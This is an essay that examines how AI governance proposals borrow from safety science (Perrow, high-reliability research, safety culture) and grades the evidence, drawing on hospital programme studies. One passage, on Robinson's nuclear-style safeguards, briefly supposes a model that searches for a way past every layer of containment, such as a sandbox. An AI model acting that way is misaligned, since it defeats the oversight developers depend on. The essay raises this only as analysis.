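# How far AI governance can rely on safety science, given its thin evidence

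## Three theories of organizational safety and why they are hard to test

Safety science is the study of how accidents happen in hazardous work and how organizations can prevent them. It developed around nuclear power, aviation, chemical plants and the military. People who write proposals for governing frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now borrow from it. They might propose that a developer should operate like a nuclear plant or an aircraft carrier, with a strong safety culture and a right for any employee to halt dangerous work.

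A comparison with another field is a fair reason to look at a practice, but rather weak evidence that the practice works. Such comparisons usually rest on normal accident theory, research into high-reliability organizations, or the idea of safety culture, and all three are harder to test than readers might expect of such well-known ideas.

### Normal accident theory

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. According to the theory, systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will sometimes fail in ways nobody can foresee or stop. Perrow's *Accidents, Normal* starts from the premise that anything in a system can fail, from the design to the operators. Designers know this and add backups and alarms. But occasionally two or more small failures interact in a way that designers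 didn't anticipate and training didn't cover, which defeats the safeguards and baffles the operators.

Interactive complexity is the potential for unexpected interactions between a system's components. It rises when one component serves several functions, or when operators have to infer the system's state from indirect readings. Tight coupling is a lack of slack, so that steps cannot be delayed or reordered and a failure spreads before anyone can step in. Perrow treats these as separate properties and makes them the two axes of a grid.

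| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, nuclear weapons |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, most manufacturing | Universities, research and development firms |

Perrow is most concerned about systems that are both complex, meaning their parts interact in unexpected ways, and tightly coupled, meaning there is little slack to contain a failure. A dam is tightly coupled but not complex, since its failure is easy to understand even when nobody can stop it. Universities are full of unexpected interactions, but they have enough slack that a dean can find a substitute for an absent teacher. When a system has both properties and could kill hundreds of people at once, Perrow advises abandoning it, scaling it back sharply, or redesigning it to be simpler and more loosely coupled.

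Three Mile Island is Perrow's model case. Four things failed; three had failed before, and the fourth was a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have handled any one of these failures, but the combination produced readings that were correct yet misleading. The operators followed their training, which made matters worse, and more than half the core melted. Perrow credits someone who arrived about two hours into the accident with the insight that saved the rest.

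Perrow applies the theory to fewer disasters than its admirers do. He argues that the Challenger space shuttle disaster, the Bhopal gas leak, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez oil spill were not true system accidents, because people made large and avoidable mistakes in all of them. Proposals that use Chernobyl to illustrate "normal accidents" therefore misapply the theory.

### High-reliability organizations

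In the mid-1980s, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, reversed Perrow's question and asked why some organizations with many opportunities to fail had not. They came to study high-reliability organizations (HROs), which researchers credit with far fewer serious accidents than their hazards would suggest. *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, a retrospective by Roberts, one of the founders, names the first three they studied: the US Navy's Nimitz-class aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California.

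*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes the best-known case, an aircraft carrier that launches and lands jets on a crowded deck even though its crew turns over almost completely every forty months. The Navy is formally a steep hierarchy, but even the lowest-ranked sailor on the flight deck has the authority and the duty to suspend operations on seeing danger, without asking a superior first. Officers may criticize the decision later, but they do not punish the sailor if it was mistaken. Constant training makes up for the turnover. When the Navy cut one carrier's preparation by two weeks to save money, the researchers judged the risks to crew and equipment visibly higher. This is the closest the article comes to testing a practice, and it relies on the researchers' observations of a single ship.

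The organizational theorist Karl Weick, who joined the Berkeley group early on, later worked with Kathleen Sutcliffe and others to boil the findings down to five principles:

- preoccupation with failure, which means treating small anomalies as warnings;
- reluctance to simplify, or not filing an odd event under a familiar, harmless heading;
- sensitivity to operations, so that managers know what the work is actually like;
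- commitment to resilience, the ability to keep going after something breaks;
- deference to expertise, with decisions moving to whoever knows most, whatever their rank.

The essay *High reliability organizations* cites the loss of the space shuttle Columbia as a breach of the rule against simplifying, because senior NASA managers grouped a foam strike during lift-off with many earlier debris strikes. Hospitals have since built programmes on the same list of rules, and Morales, Hilton and colleagues (2026) review such programmes in *High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and staff*.

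### Safety culture

Safety culture means the shared values and habits that determine how an organization treats safety when it conflicts with other aims. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term in 1986, in its review of the Chernobyl explosion. In the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), the group defined it as the characteristics and attitudes that ensure safety issues "receive the attention warranted by their significance". This definition describes a result without specifying what produces it. The group also admitted that there was no consensus on the term's meaning, and expected everyone in the industry to respond, "But this is what we do already".

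In 1986 Soviet experts blamed the Chernobyl accident on operators who had broken the rules, and the IAEA's advisory group found this plausible. The group's later report, *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), drew on much more knowledge of the reactor. Emergency rods meant to shut down the reaction could at first increase it in the lower part of the core, and took 18 seconds to go in fully. The instruments for calculating a key safety margin were about 50 metres from the control console and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce each result. Designers, operators and regulators had also communicated badly.

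*Three Decades after Chernobyl* points out that the group kept some of its emphasis on a missing safety culture, even though the account of the causes changed a great deal. The culture may have been deficient everywhere, from the design office to the control room, or the concept may be loose enough to fit whatever investigators find. The Chernobyl evidence doesn't rule out either reading. Researchers who want something firmer usually measure a related but not identical concept, safety climate, meaning what employees say in surveys about how seriously their organization takes safety.

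### Luck or good organization

Normal accident theory and high-reliability research appear to make competing claims that evidence could test. The political scientist Scott Sagan tried to test them in *The limits of safety* (1993), using the American nuclear arsenal as his case. Borrie (2014), in *A Limit to Safety*, reprints Sagan's table comparing the two theories. High-reliability theorists hold that backups make a system safer and that organizations learn from their accidents. Normal accident theorists hold that backups add complexity and encourage risk-taking, and that denial and faulty reporting severely impair learning.

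The arsenal's record looked perfect because it included no accidental detonation or accidental war, but there had been many near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Borrie retells several. In 1961 a B-52 bomber released two four-megaton bombs over Goldsboro, North Carolina. One began its detonation process, and a single low-voltage switch stopped it after every other safety system had failed. On 3 June 1980 a computer chip failed at NORAD, the North American air defence command, and its screens showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Staff took some time to establish that it was a false alarm. Sagan concluded that normal accident theory fitted this history better, and that anyone who trusts the weapons to stay safe should not appeal to "a perfect safety record that never really existed".

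*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, by Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, replies that the same incidents can support either side. At Goldsboro, the last switch prevented a detonation. At NORAD, people checked the warning and nobody launched. According to *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, the United States stopped keeping armed bombers in the air the day after a bomber carrying four nuclear bombs crashed near Thule, Greenland, in 1968. The quick change could show an organization that learns, or one that missed an obvious danger until plutonium had spilled.

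Near misses are still evidence about risk. Hellman compares the decades without nuclear war to a run of coin tosses that all came up the same way. If the coin sometimes teetered on its edge before falling, an observer who saw that knows more than one who recorded only the results. President Kennedy put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. Hellman's argument seems right, and it weakens the claim that the record was perfect. But it does not explain why war was avoided each time. To explain that, we would want to know how often each safeguard held across all the mishaps that tested it, and we cannot calculate that from a collection of the most frightening ones.

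Leveson and colleagues also object that Perrow's grid predicts badly. Nuclear weapons and airliners sit in its dangerous corner and have excellent safety records, while oil refineries, chemical plants and mines have poor ones. The objection is only partly fair. Perrow puts chemical plants in the dangerous corner too, and his theory concerns rare system accidents, whereas most deaths in mining come from ordinary breakdowns that he calls preventable. But this defence leaves only a handful of events with which to test the theory, and somebody has to classify them after the fact.

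The case for high-reliability theory is no stronger. Leveson and colleagues point out that air traffic control, one of its main examples of a complex, tightly coupled system that works, is neither complex nor tightly coupled. Controllers keep aircraft well apart and divide the sky into separate sectors so that there is time to correct a mistake. Perrow would expect such a system to be safe. The two camps were largely studying different kinds of system.

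### Four weaknesses that recur

Serious accidents are rare. Perrow notes that hundreds of chemical plants with the potential for a disaster like Bhopal ran for decades, but only one such disaster occurred. The US government counted 17 releases in 20 years that could have been as bad if the other conditions had been present. If a plant adopts a new practice and then goes ten years without a catastrophe, that is very weak evidence that the practice works, because the plant would most likely have had none anyway. Researchers instead use minor injuries, near misses or surveys, but then they need to show that these measures correlate with disasters.

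Researchers also pick their cases by outcome. The Berkeley group studied what organizations with good records did, which cannot show whether organizations with bad records did the same. Roberts concedes that most work in the field still proceeds this way. She tells a story, which she calls apocryphal, about an artillery crew around the start of the Second World War. Whenever the gun fired, one man stood to the side with his arm out and his fist clenched. Nobody knew why until a veteran of the previous war explained that the man was holding the horses, a job left over from when horses pulled the guns. Someone studying why the crew shot well might have mistaken this habit for a cause. Accident investigators start from bad outcomes instead. They find conditions A and B before an explosion and blame them, but Perrow complains that no one studies the plants that had A and B and did not explode.

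The theories' key terms are loosely defined. Roberts once proposed calling an organization highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically on tens of thousands of occasions and did not. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) objects that nearly any hazardous business still in operation would pass this test, and that aircraft carrier landings in fact have a relatively high accident rate. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he may have judged some systems complex and tightly coupled partly because they had accidents, which would make his theory circular. The definitions of safety culture collected in *What is safety culture?*, from the British rail safety body RSSB, range from "a safety ethic" to "the way we do things around here".

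Finally, none of this founding work had a concurrent control group, meaning similar organizations that did not use the practice and were observed over the same period. Perrow worked mainly from accidents, the Berkeley researchers from three organizations they admired, and the IAEA's group from one explosion.

### What a fair comparison needs

An example with invented numbers shows why that last gap matters. A regulator oversees 100 identical plants, each averaging four reportable incidents a year. In any one year, about five of them will have eight or more incidents by chance. The regulator sends those five a safety programme, and the next year they average about four. Incidents have fallen by more than half, even though the programme had no effect. Statisticians call this return to the usual level regression to the mean. It is easy to mistake for the effect of a safety reform, because organizations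 tend to adopt reforms just after something has gone wrong.

A controlled comparison avoids this problem. The regulator gives the programme to some of the plants that had a bad year, withholds it from others, and checks whether the first group improves more. This works only if the two groups are otherwise alike. If managers volunteer for the programme, and the volunteers also have newer equipment, the equipment is a confounder, something else that goes along with the programme and could explain the result. Choosing the participating plants at random removes that link on average, though with only a few plants the groups can still differ by chance.

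Even a fair comparison gives an uncertain answer, and a confidence interval shows how much of the uncertainty comes from chance. In *The Relationship between High-reliability practice and Hospital-acquired conditions*, Randall, Slovensky and colleagues (2021) surveyed children's hospitals and included 25 of them in their results. They report an odds ratio of 0.63 for the safety culture score, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.42 to 0.95. A ratio of 1 would mean no association between the score and patient harm, and a ratio below 1 means less harm where scores were higher. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95 in 100 intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. For the overall high-reliability score, the ratio was 0.91, with an interval from 0.78 to 1.05. That interval includes 1, so the data are compatible with no association, but they are also compatible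 with a useful one. The study therefore did not show that high-reliability practice makes no difference.

The confidence interval of 0.42 to 0.95 accounts only for chance. Randall and colleagues ran no experiment, so the hospitals with better safety cultures might also have had, say, more nurses per patient, and the interval does not account for such differences.

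## Finding the borrowed claim in an AI governance proposal

Writers on AI have used these theories since at least 2018, when Matthijs Maas applied Perrow's idea of normal accidents to AI and Thomas Dietterich applied high-reliability research to the organizations that deploy it. By autumn 2026 the same comparisons were appearing in news headlines. To judge an AI governance proposal that uses them, a reader has to find where it depends on evidence from another industry. This can be difficult, because an author may mention Chernobyl on every page without relying on it, or base the whole argument on a comparison with aviation that appears only once.

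### What the proposals ask for and what they cite

*Organizational Risks* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) uses all three theories. It takes from Perrow the view that accidents in complex systems are hard to avoid, and concludes that AI developers should concentrate on stopping accidents from growing into catastrophes. It then cites reactors, aircraft carriers and air traffic control as hazardous systems that some organizations run without catastrophe. It credits a strong safety culture and habits such as studying every near miss, and recommends the same to AI developers. It cautions that these practices are "not a panacea" because they may not be enough for AI, but that caveat doesn't address whether the practices produced the good safety records.

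The same chapter criticizes most AI organizations for judging technical safety measures by gut feeling and appeals to authority, and it calls for measurements showing that each one reduces overall risk. This is a good standard, but the chapter's own advice on organizations doesn't meet it, because the support consists of famous disasters and organizations with good records.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws on a longer list of disasters, including Bhopal, the Challenger shuttle and the Therac-25, a radiation machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s. It calls for AI organizations to create senior roles for safety staff, reward "curmudgeons" who criticize everything, examine themselves after near misses, and keep records that make requirements and responsibilities traceable. It cites Perrow, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, and the sociologist Diane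 Vaughan, who studied the decisions behind the Challenger launch.

These sources disagree more than the citations suggest. Kroll and colleagues call it a misconception that such disasters come from unforeseeable interactions in complex systems. They argue that people knew of the hazards and organizations failed to act, and they include Three Mile Island among their examples. Perrow treated Three Mile Island as the model case of an accident that nobody could foresee. Giving critics more power might have prevented the accident if people knew of the hazard and were ignored. But if nobody could have known, critics would have had nothing to report, and Perrow's advice to simplify the system or give it up looks more relevant.

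In October 2026 two writers proposed nuclear power as a model for AI companies, but they wanted to copy different parts of it. David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and explained why in *The Atlantic*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reports his argument that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and that this no longer works as AI grows more capable. Robinson wants AI firms to learn from nuclear plants' layers of backup and slow planning. He also criticizes OpenAI's safety culture. Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, reports his view that the "culture is broken" there.

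Headlines can change what a proposal asks for. In Constantin's article, AI labs should be *run* like nuclear plants, while in Chen (2026), *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, they should be *regulated* like them. A company can add backup systems without a regulator, or get a license with few of them in place, so evidence for one measure is not evidence for the other.

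The second writer, Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, wants the industry to police itself. Bhardwaj argues that the largest AI firms are hostages of one another because one reckless firm puts pressure on the rest to follow, and cites nuclear power as an industry that had a similar problem and "managed to self-regulate". Bhardwaj still considers government regulation essential, but sees action by the companies as the more immediate question. By contrast, the Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that a voluntary accord among AI companies will need binding enforcement or federal oversight. Nuclear self-regulation also has difficulties. Futurism reports that several new nuclear companies are avoiding requests to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's safety body.

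*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes eight principles for how researchers document and check claims about safety, in the spirit of aviation, medicine and nuclear power. One principle is independent verification. In a pilot, Navaie read ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems' goals and behaviour acceptable to people, and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central result. The sample is small and one person did the coding, but the top of the 95% confidence interval is only about 28%, so papers that cite such checks are probably uncommon. The pilot doesn't show whether more independent verification would prevent harm.

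### Vocabulary, ideas and evidence

Authors use safety science in three ways, and only one of them requires the borrowed theory to be true.

Some authors turn to safety science for its vocabulary. Vaughan's phrase "normalization of deviance" describes how people gradually come to accept warning signs as routine. A manager at an AI developer who has watched colleagues dismiss the same failed test five times may find the phrase useful, whether or not Vaughan was right about NASA. "Near miss" and "tight coupling" may be useful in the same way. But people can mistake a name for an explanation. Calling a company's safety culture broken, for example, tells readers that something is wrong there but may add little about what.

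Nuclear history also shows that an accident can set back a whole industry, whatever its cause. This political lesson does not depend on theories of organization. According to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, Japan halted its plans for new reactors after the Fukushima disaster, and Germany shut all 17 of its nuclear plants.

Other authors draw ideas from safety science. Navaie notes that aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and calls the figure "a motivating analogy". Navaie takes from aviation the principle that the evidence for a safety claim should be more stringent when a failure would be more severe and harder to reverse. This principle does not depend on the aviation target. Navaie does not want to set a similar target for AI, which lacks the failure statistics, well-defined ways of failing and stable conditions that would make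 it meaningful.

Finally, a proposal can use safety science as evidence, arguing that a practice will reduce harm at an AI developer because it reduced harm in another industry. This use requires the theory to be true. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues write that organizations with a strong safety culture can avoid catastrophes, and they recommend building one. Their recommendation assumes that safety culture helps cause a good safety record. If safety culture is only something that well-run, well-funded organizations also tend to have, the recommendation loses most of its support.

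Authors move between these uses without saying so, and sometimes the most prominent comparison is not the one that matters. Navaie's aviation figure does not support any claim. Later in the paper, though, Navaie compares the proposed code with clinical research, where structured standards of evidence "demonstrably improve" the reliability of claims about treatments. This comparison is evidence, because if such standards had made no difference in medicine, there would be less reason to expect much from them in AI.

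One way to find the borrowed claim is to delete the comparison and see what remains of the argument. Navaie's principle still stands without the billion flight hours, and Bhardwaj can still argue that AI firms have a common interest in restraining one another without comparing them to nuclear power. But the deletion removes the reassurance that an industry in this position can restrain itself, so a reader should look for evidence of that.

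### Four claims inside one comparison

Anyone who recommends a practice to AI developers because a safe industry uses it is making four claims:

1. The source industry is safe.
2. The practice caused the safety.
3. The cause would also work at an AI developer.
4. The benefit exceeds the cost.

The first claim needs an accident rate, with a stated period and the number of opportunities for failure. It is usually the best supported of the four, and authors tend to write the most about it.

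The second requires comparing organizations that had the practice with organizations that did not, and disasters alone cannot provide that comparison. Kroll and colleagues list conditions that precede disasters, including permanent rush, weak internal controls and a culture of "no bad news", and say these are widespread in the information technology sector. That may well be true, but then Perrow's complaint about accident investigators applies. If the conditions are so common, most of the organizations that have them have not had a disaster.

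The third claim is about transfer, the step from "it worked there" to "it will work at an AI developer". Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing, when it added a new subsystem to its 737 MAX-8 airliner, argued to regulators that the subsystem's success in a military tanker aircraft was sufficient evidence. The airliner's version differed in important ways, and Boeing did not tell the pilots. Fatal accidents followed, and regulators grounded the fleet for well over a year. Kroll and colleagues use the case to illustrate business pressure, but it also shows transfer failing between two aircraft from the same manufacturer, which are far more alike than a reactor and an AI developer.

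The fourth claim needs an estimate of the harm prevented, to weigh against money, delay and side effects. This comparison matters because a developer that spends its safety budget on one practice cannot spend it on another. Authors often leave the estimate out, perhaps because it seems tasteless to ask what safety costs.

Even if no single doubt about the four claims seems damning, together they can make it unlikely that all four are true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader thinks the first claim is 90% likely to be true and gives the others 60%, 50% and 70%, each assuming the earlier claims hold. Multiplying these gives about a 19% chance that all four are true.

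That is the probability that the whole borrowed argument is sound. The practice itself may be more likely to work, since it might help an AI developer for reasons unrelated to the source industry. An author who knows of such reasons should give them, and can then go back to using the comparison as a source of ideas.

### Robinson's sentence, taken apart

Robinson's central recommendation is a good test because it is short and sounds obviously right. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* reports his argument that leading AI labs need to operate like the aviation or nuclear industry. They should plan carefully and back up each safeguard with others, so that an "occasional and inevitable human error" cannot end in catastrophe.

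It helps to separate the diagnosis from the proposed remedy first. Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, so he was well placed to observe "the speed and flexibility with which people operate", which he blames for its recent mistakes. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. Constantin also reports that it shelved a launch that same week because the model had failed the company's own safety tests. The decision could be a sign of the care that Robinson found missing, or one good decision in a hurried company. Either way, his testimony can show that OpenAI has a problem, but not that nuclear practice would fix it.

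*Is the source industry safe?* Robinson names two industries, airlines and nuclear power. Airlines make enough flights for a meaningful accident rate to be calculated, but nuclear plants have had so few severe accidents that their rate is much less certain.

*Did the practice cause the safety?* Besides redundancy and planning, both industries have licensing, lengthy training and outside regulators, and Robinson's sentence gives no reason to credit the backups over the other practices. A general appeal to safety science can't settle this either, because high-reliability theorists and normal accident theorists disagree about whether backups make a system safer.

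*Would it work at an AI developer?* A second safeguard catches what the first one misses, provided that the two do not fail together. For example, an engineer might misconfigure a sandbox, the closed environment in which a developer tests a model. If a separate system blocks the network connection, the model still cannot reach the internet, so the reasoning seems to carry over to this case. But Robinson also warns about "artificial minds that could be smarter than we are". A model that searches for a way past every layer is a different hazard, and his sentence covers only mistakes like the engineer's.

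*Does the benefit justify the delay?* Chen quotes Robinson asking for "careful, time-consuming planning". How much time it would take, and how much harm the delay would prevent, still need to be estimated. Whether the delay is justified depends partly on competitors, since a careful developer that slows down alone may fall behind a careless one. It would lose less if the whole industry slowed down, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for and OpenAI's Sam Altman has supported.

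A narrower recommendation still holds: no single mistake by one employee should be enough to connect an untested model to the internet. A developer could check whether it meets that standard by deliberately making such mistakes under safe conditions and counting how many its other safeguards catch. Although the idea came from nuclear power and aviation, this test would provide evidence from the developer's own systems.

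### Grading the evidence for the causal claim

The evidence is usually thinnest for the second claim, that the practice caused the safety. A rough scale helps in comparing proposals. The examples in the table are invented, and all concern a rule that any employee may halt dangerous work.

| Grade | What the researchers did | Example | Main remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled trial | Gave the practice to some organizations and withheld it from others, preferably at random | A regulator draws lots to decide which 50 of 100 plants introduce the rule this year | Too few organizations, or too few accidents to count |
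| Natural experiment | Found a case where something outside the organizations' control decided who got the practice | One state requires the rule and its neighbour does not | The two states may have differed in other ways |
| Correlation | Compared organizations that already had more or less of the practice | Plants with the rule report fewer injuries | Confounders, such as newer equipment |
| Case study | Examined one or a few organizations closely | A plant with an excellent record has the rule | Plants with bad records may have it too |
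| Assertion | Offered no study, or relied on somebody else's word | An expert recommends the rule | Everything above |

A claim's grade depends on the original research, however many respectable authors have cited it. If a proposal cites a review, the review cites a book, and the book describes three admired organizations, the grade is "case study". A fall in accidents at a single organization also gets that grade, because there is nothing to compare it with.

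A grade describes only a study's method. A large controlled trial that finds no effect is strong evidence against a practice, and a careful natural experiment can be stronger evidence than a botched trial. Case studies alone can settle some questions. The Berkeley group's study of an aircraft carrier proves that a steep hierarchy can let its lowest-ranked sailors stop operations, but it doesn't prove that this is why the carrier had few accidents.

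Most of the AI proposals rank near the bottom of the scale. Robinson's sentence is an assertion. Hendrycks and colleagues and Kroll and colleagues draw mainly on case studies, many of which researchers chose because something had gone wrong. Bhardwaj's nuclear precedent is the history of one industry, so it is a case study until someone finds a suitable comparison. Navaie tested the proposed code's scoring system on eight papers and reports an agreement score of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This suggests that people can apply the code consistently. The claim that the code makes research more reliable is still an assertion, and Navaie presents the exercise as a feasibility test, with a four-stage validation plan to follow.

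Some authors openly admit the gap in the evidence. *Managing the Unexpected*, the book in which Weick and Sutcliffe set out their principles for high-reliability organizations, recommends many changes to an organization's culture. In the LessWrong post *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, the author writes, after about ten hours with this literature, of being puzzled that the book's advice never comes with the statement "we tried these interventions and it worked". The author had read a summary before buying the book, so the criticism may not apply to all of it, but it is right to ask whether the interventions were tried and whether they worked.

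The author then looked for organizations that had tried, and found a report on a hospital programme in which serious safety events fell to zero over nine years. The author openly disbelieved the figure. The hospital defined a serious safety event as a departure from the standard of care that caused more than minor temporary harm, so the count depends on how staff interpreted the standard and whether they kept it constant. On the scale above, the result is a case study unless the researchers also followed similar hospitals without the programme. The author also doubted that the advice would suit AI research, where mistakes take longer to discover than on a flight deck.

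In a later review of the post, the author describes reusing the hospital's graph in another essay as a rough lower bound on how long an organization might take to change its culture. The author assumed the graph was "exaggerated and confused", and said so.

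## Checking the evidence for high-reliability practices

Aircraft carriers and air traffic controllers did not set out to become high-reliability organizations (HROs). Researchers gave them the label later, so there is no start date for a before-and-after comparison of their accidents. Hospitals, however, have deliberately tried to become HROs. *Becoming a High Reliability Organization* (2008), from the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, gave hospital leaders practical advice on doing so. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, also promoted the idea. Writing for the Commission, Chassin and Loeb argued in *High-Reliability Health Care* (2013) that no hospital had yet achieved consistent excellence and that methods adapted from airlines and nuclear plants might help hospitals achieve it.

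Hospitals also harm patients often enough to measure. A reactor operator can go a whole career without seeing a meltdown, but infections, falls and medication errors are routine in a large hospital. This is why most tests of high-reliability practices come from health care. Morales and colleagues mention an earlier review of all industries that found only five empirical studies of high-reliability programmes, three of them in health care.

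### Four programmes with large falls in harm

In 2019 the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs the country's largest integrated health system, began introducing high-reliability principles in its hospitals. The VA Evidence Synthesis Program looked for evidence that these principles work and found reports from seven health care organizations. The four most comprehensive programmes all counted serious safety events.

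| Programme | Time since start | Fall in serious safety events |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio Children's Hospital Association (eight hospitals) | 2 years | 55% |
| Nationwide Children's Hospital | 2 years | 83% |
| Cincinnati Children's Hospital | 4 years | 67% |
| Genesis Health System | 9 years | 100% |

These improvements are large enough to take seriously, but they are less independent than they look. All four programmes used the same consulting firm, Healthcare Performance Improvement, and the statewide programme may well have included Nationwide and Cincinnati, which are both in Ohio. The reviewers also suggested that the benefit grew with time, but four results seem to be weak evidence for this, especially when the 83% fall took two years and the 67% fall took four.

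The programmes combined many activities, such as training staff to prevent errors, coaching by colleagues, short safety meetings and better investigations. Nationwide also increased its quality-improvement staff from 8 to 33 between 2007 and 2012, and their budget from $690,000 to $3.3 million. The 25 extra people looking for problems might have reduced harm whatever theory the hospital had taught them.

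The reviewers rated the strength of the evidence as low. Each programme had only one study, which was of fair quality, and few studies recorded whether staff kept up the new practices. Most importantly, no study had a concurrent control group. One of the hospitals conceded that its new electronic records and better treatment of particular diseases might have contributed to the improvement.

### Falls that would have happened anyway

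An invented example shows how much a missing control group can matter. A hospital averages five serious events a year, with no trend. After a year with eight, the alarmed board joins a high-reliability programme that has no effect. The best forecast for the next year is still five events, a fall of 37.5%. If the events occur independently, there is about a one in four chance of three or fewer, which the hospital could report as a fall of at least 62.5%.

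Regression to the mean is unlikely to explain everything in the table. It produces a single drop back to the usual level, whereas Genesis reported reaching zero after nine years. The effect also depends on when a hospital joins. The VA reviewers noted that many hospitals in these studies were already high performers, and a hospital that joins after an unusually good year will probably see its numbers get worse. Telling these cases apart requires several years of counts from before the programme started, but the baselines in the review cover only 12 months.

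A general improvement across hospitals is harder to rule out. *Hospitals' safety gains grow*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes an analysis of 705 American hospitals by an industry association and the data company Vizient. Patients in the second quarter of 2025 were nearly 30% more likely to survive than similarly ill patients in 2019. These figures come from the industry and cover later years than the four programmes, but they suggest how much a hospital might improve by doing only what other hospitals do.

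### Early adopters against later ones

The VA reviewers proposed introducing the principles at some sites while others waited. The VA's own programme came fairly close to this. *Implementation of a High-Reliability Organization Framework* (Sawyer, Thiyarajan and colleagues, 2024) compared the 18 facilities that started in 2019 with 121 others.

Morales and colleagues report that the score for teamwork rose by 4.87 at the 18 early facilities and by 4.41 at the others. In a before-and-after study of the early facilities alone, the whole 4.87 would have looked like an effect of the programme. The early facilities did better on openness about errors (up 4.95 against 3.25) and on fair treatment of staff who make mistakes (up 0.32, against a fall of 0.60). Staff there also reported more safety events. But there was no significant difference in serious safety events. Adverse events, a category of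 lesser harm, rose slightly at the early facilities and fell at the others.

The comparison is better than anything in the 2019 review, but it has two problems. The other 121 facilities began their own programmes in 2020 and 2021, so any real benefit would have started to appear in both groups. The VA also chose its first sites for their readiness, as shown by good safety performance, committed leaders and engaged staff. Such leaders might have raised the culture scores anyway. Regression to the mean could also have contributed to the rise in adverse events, because sites chosen partly for having few of them tend to have somewhat more later. The rise is therefore poor evidence that the programme did any damage.

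The reviewers seem too pessimistic in thinking randomized trials impractical for such a complicated programme. The VA was going to stagger the start dates anyway, so it could have drawn lots to decide which of the ready facilities went first.

Low statistical power, meaning too little data to detect a real effect, could also explain the missing effect on serious events. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 18 hospitals have 36 serious events a year in total and a programme prevents a fifth of them, leaving about 29. Without the programme, chance alone would produce 29 or fewer in about one year in seven, so a single year's count could not show whether the programme worked. Morales and colleagues report that the difference was not significant, but that does not establish how large a benefit the comparison could have missed.

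### Comparing hospitals by maturity

Randall and colleagues scored children's hospitals on maturity, meaning how far each had put high-reliability practices in place. Scores ranged from 28 to 53. The overall odds ratio of 0.91 (interval 0.78 to 1.05) is for a one-point difference in score, but a more typical gap between two hospitals is one standard deviation, or 6.5 points. For a gap of that size, the interval widens to roughly 0.20 to 1.37, so the more mature hospital might have anywhere from 80% lower to 37% higher odds of being in a worse group for patient harm.

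The safety culture score was associated with less harm, but it was the only one of the four scores Randall and colleagues tested that passed the usual threshold for significance. If there were no real associations, four independent tests would produce at least one such result about 19% of the time. The true figure here is probably somewhat lower, because the overall score includes the other three and so the tests aren't independent.

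The sample may also be unusual, since only 49 of the 95 invited hospitals replied and only 25 had usable data. The researchers adjusted for nursing hours, an obvious confounder, and found that hospitals with more nursing hours per patient recorded more harm. The extra nursing is unlikely to have caused the harm. Sicker patients need more nursing, and a nurse with more time may notice more harm. Either explanation would mean that the harm count partly reflects something other than how safe the hospital is.

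In a third comparison, this time of harm to staff, *Exploring the impact of high reliability organization implementation on patient handling injury* (Morales, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) studied injuries from lifting and moving patients at 124 VA facilities in 2024. Injuries were not significantly associated with how long a facility had run its high-reliability programme or how its staff rated the programme. In the fullest model, the earliest adopters had about 8% more injuries than the latest adopters, but the uncertainty interval runs from 27% fewer to 59% more.

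This result has little bearing on patient safety. Every facility had started the programme by 2022, and average staff ratings ranged only from 3.75 in the newest group to 3.83 in the oldest on a five-point scale. It is also not very obvious why a programme designed to prevent medical errors should prevent back injuries. The study is more useful as evidence against the broad claim that high-reliability principles make an organization safer in every respect, because if that were true, we would expect the study to show some effect.

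### The favourable results

The best positive evidence comes from a study by Lyren and colleagues, which Morales and colleagues summarize. It followed 32 children's hospitals from 2012 to 2015 as they trained staff in high-reliability principles. Serious safety events fell by 32%, from 0.77 to 0.52 per 10,000 patient days. Eight of the nine common types of hospital-acquired harm that the study tracked also fell, by 9% to 71%.

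One hospital's bad year could not easily produce a fall across 32 hospitals, so regression to the mean is less of a worry. The improvement is also smaller than any in the 2019 table, so it is a more believable guide to what an ordinary hospital might expect. But the study did not follow similar hospitals outside the network, so a general trend could explain some of the fall.

It is also unclear what the hospitals were testing. Randall and colleagues, who drew their sample from the same network, report that the network required members to use care bundles. These are fixed sets of good practices for preventing one harm, such as infection from a tube in a large vein. A bundle could prevent infections in a hospital whose managers had never heard of high-reliability theory. Randall and colleagues regard bundles as an application of the theory, but on that view almost any careful medicine could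 be credited to it.

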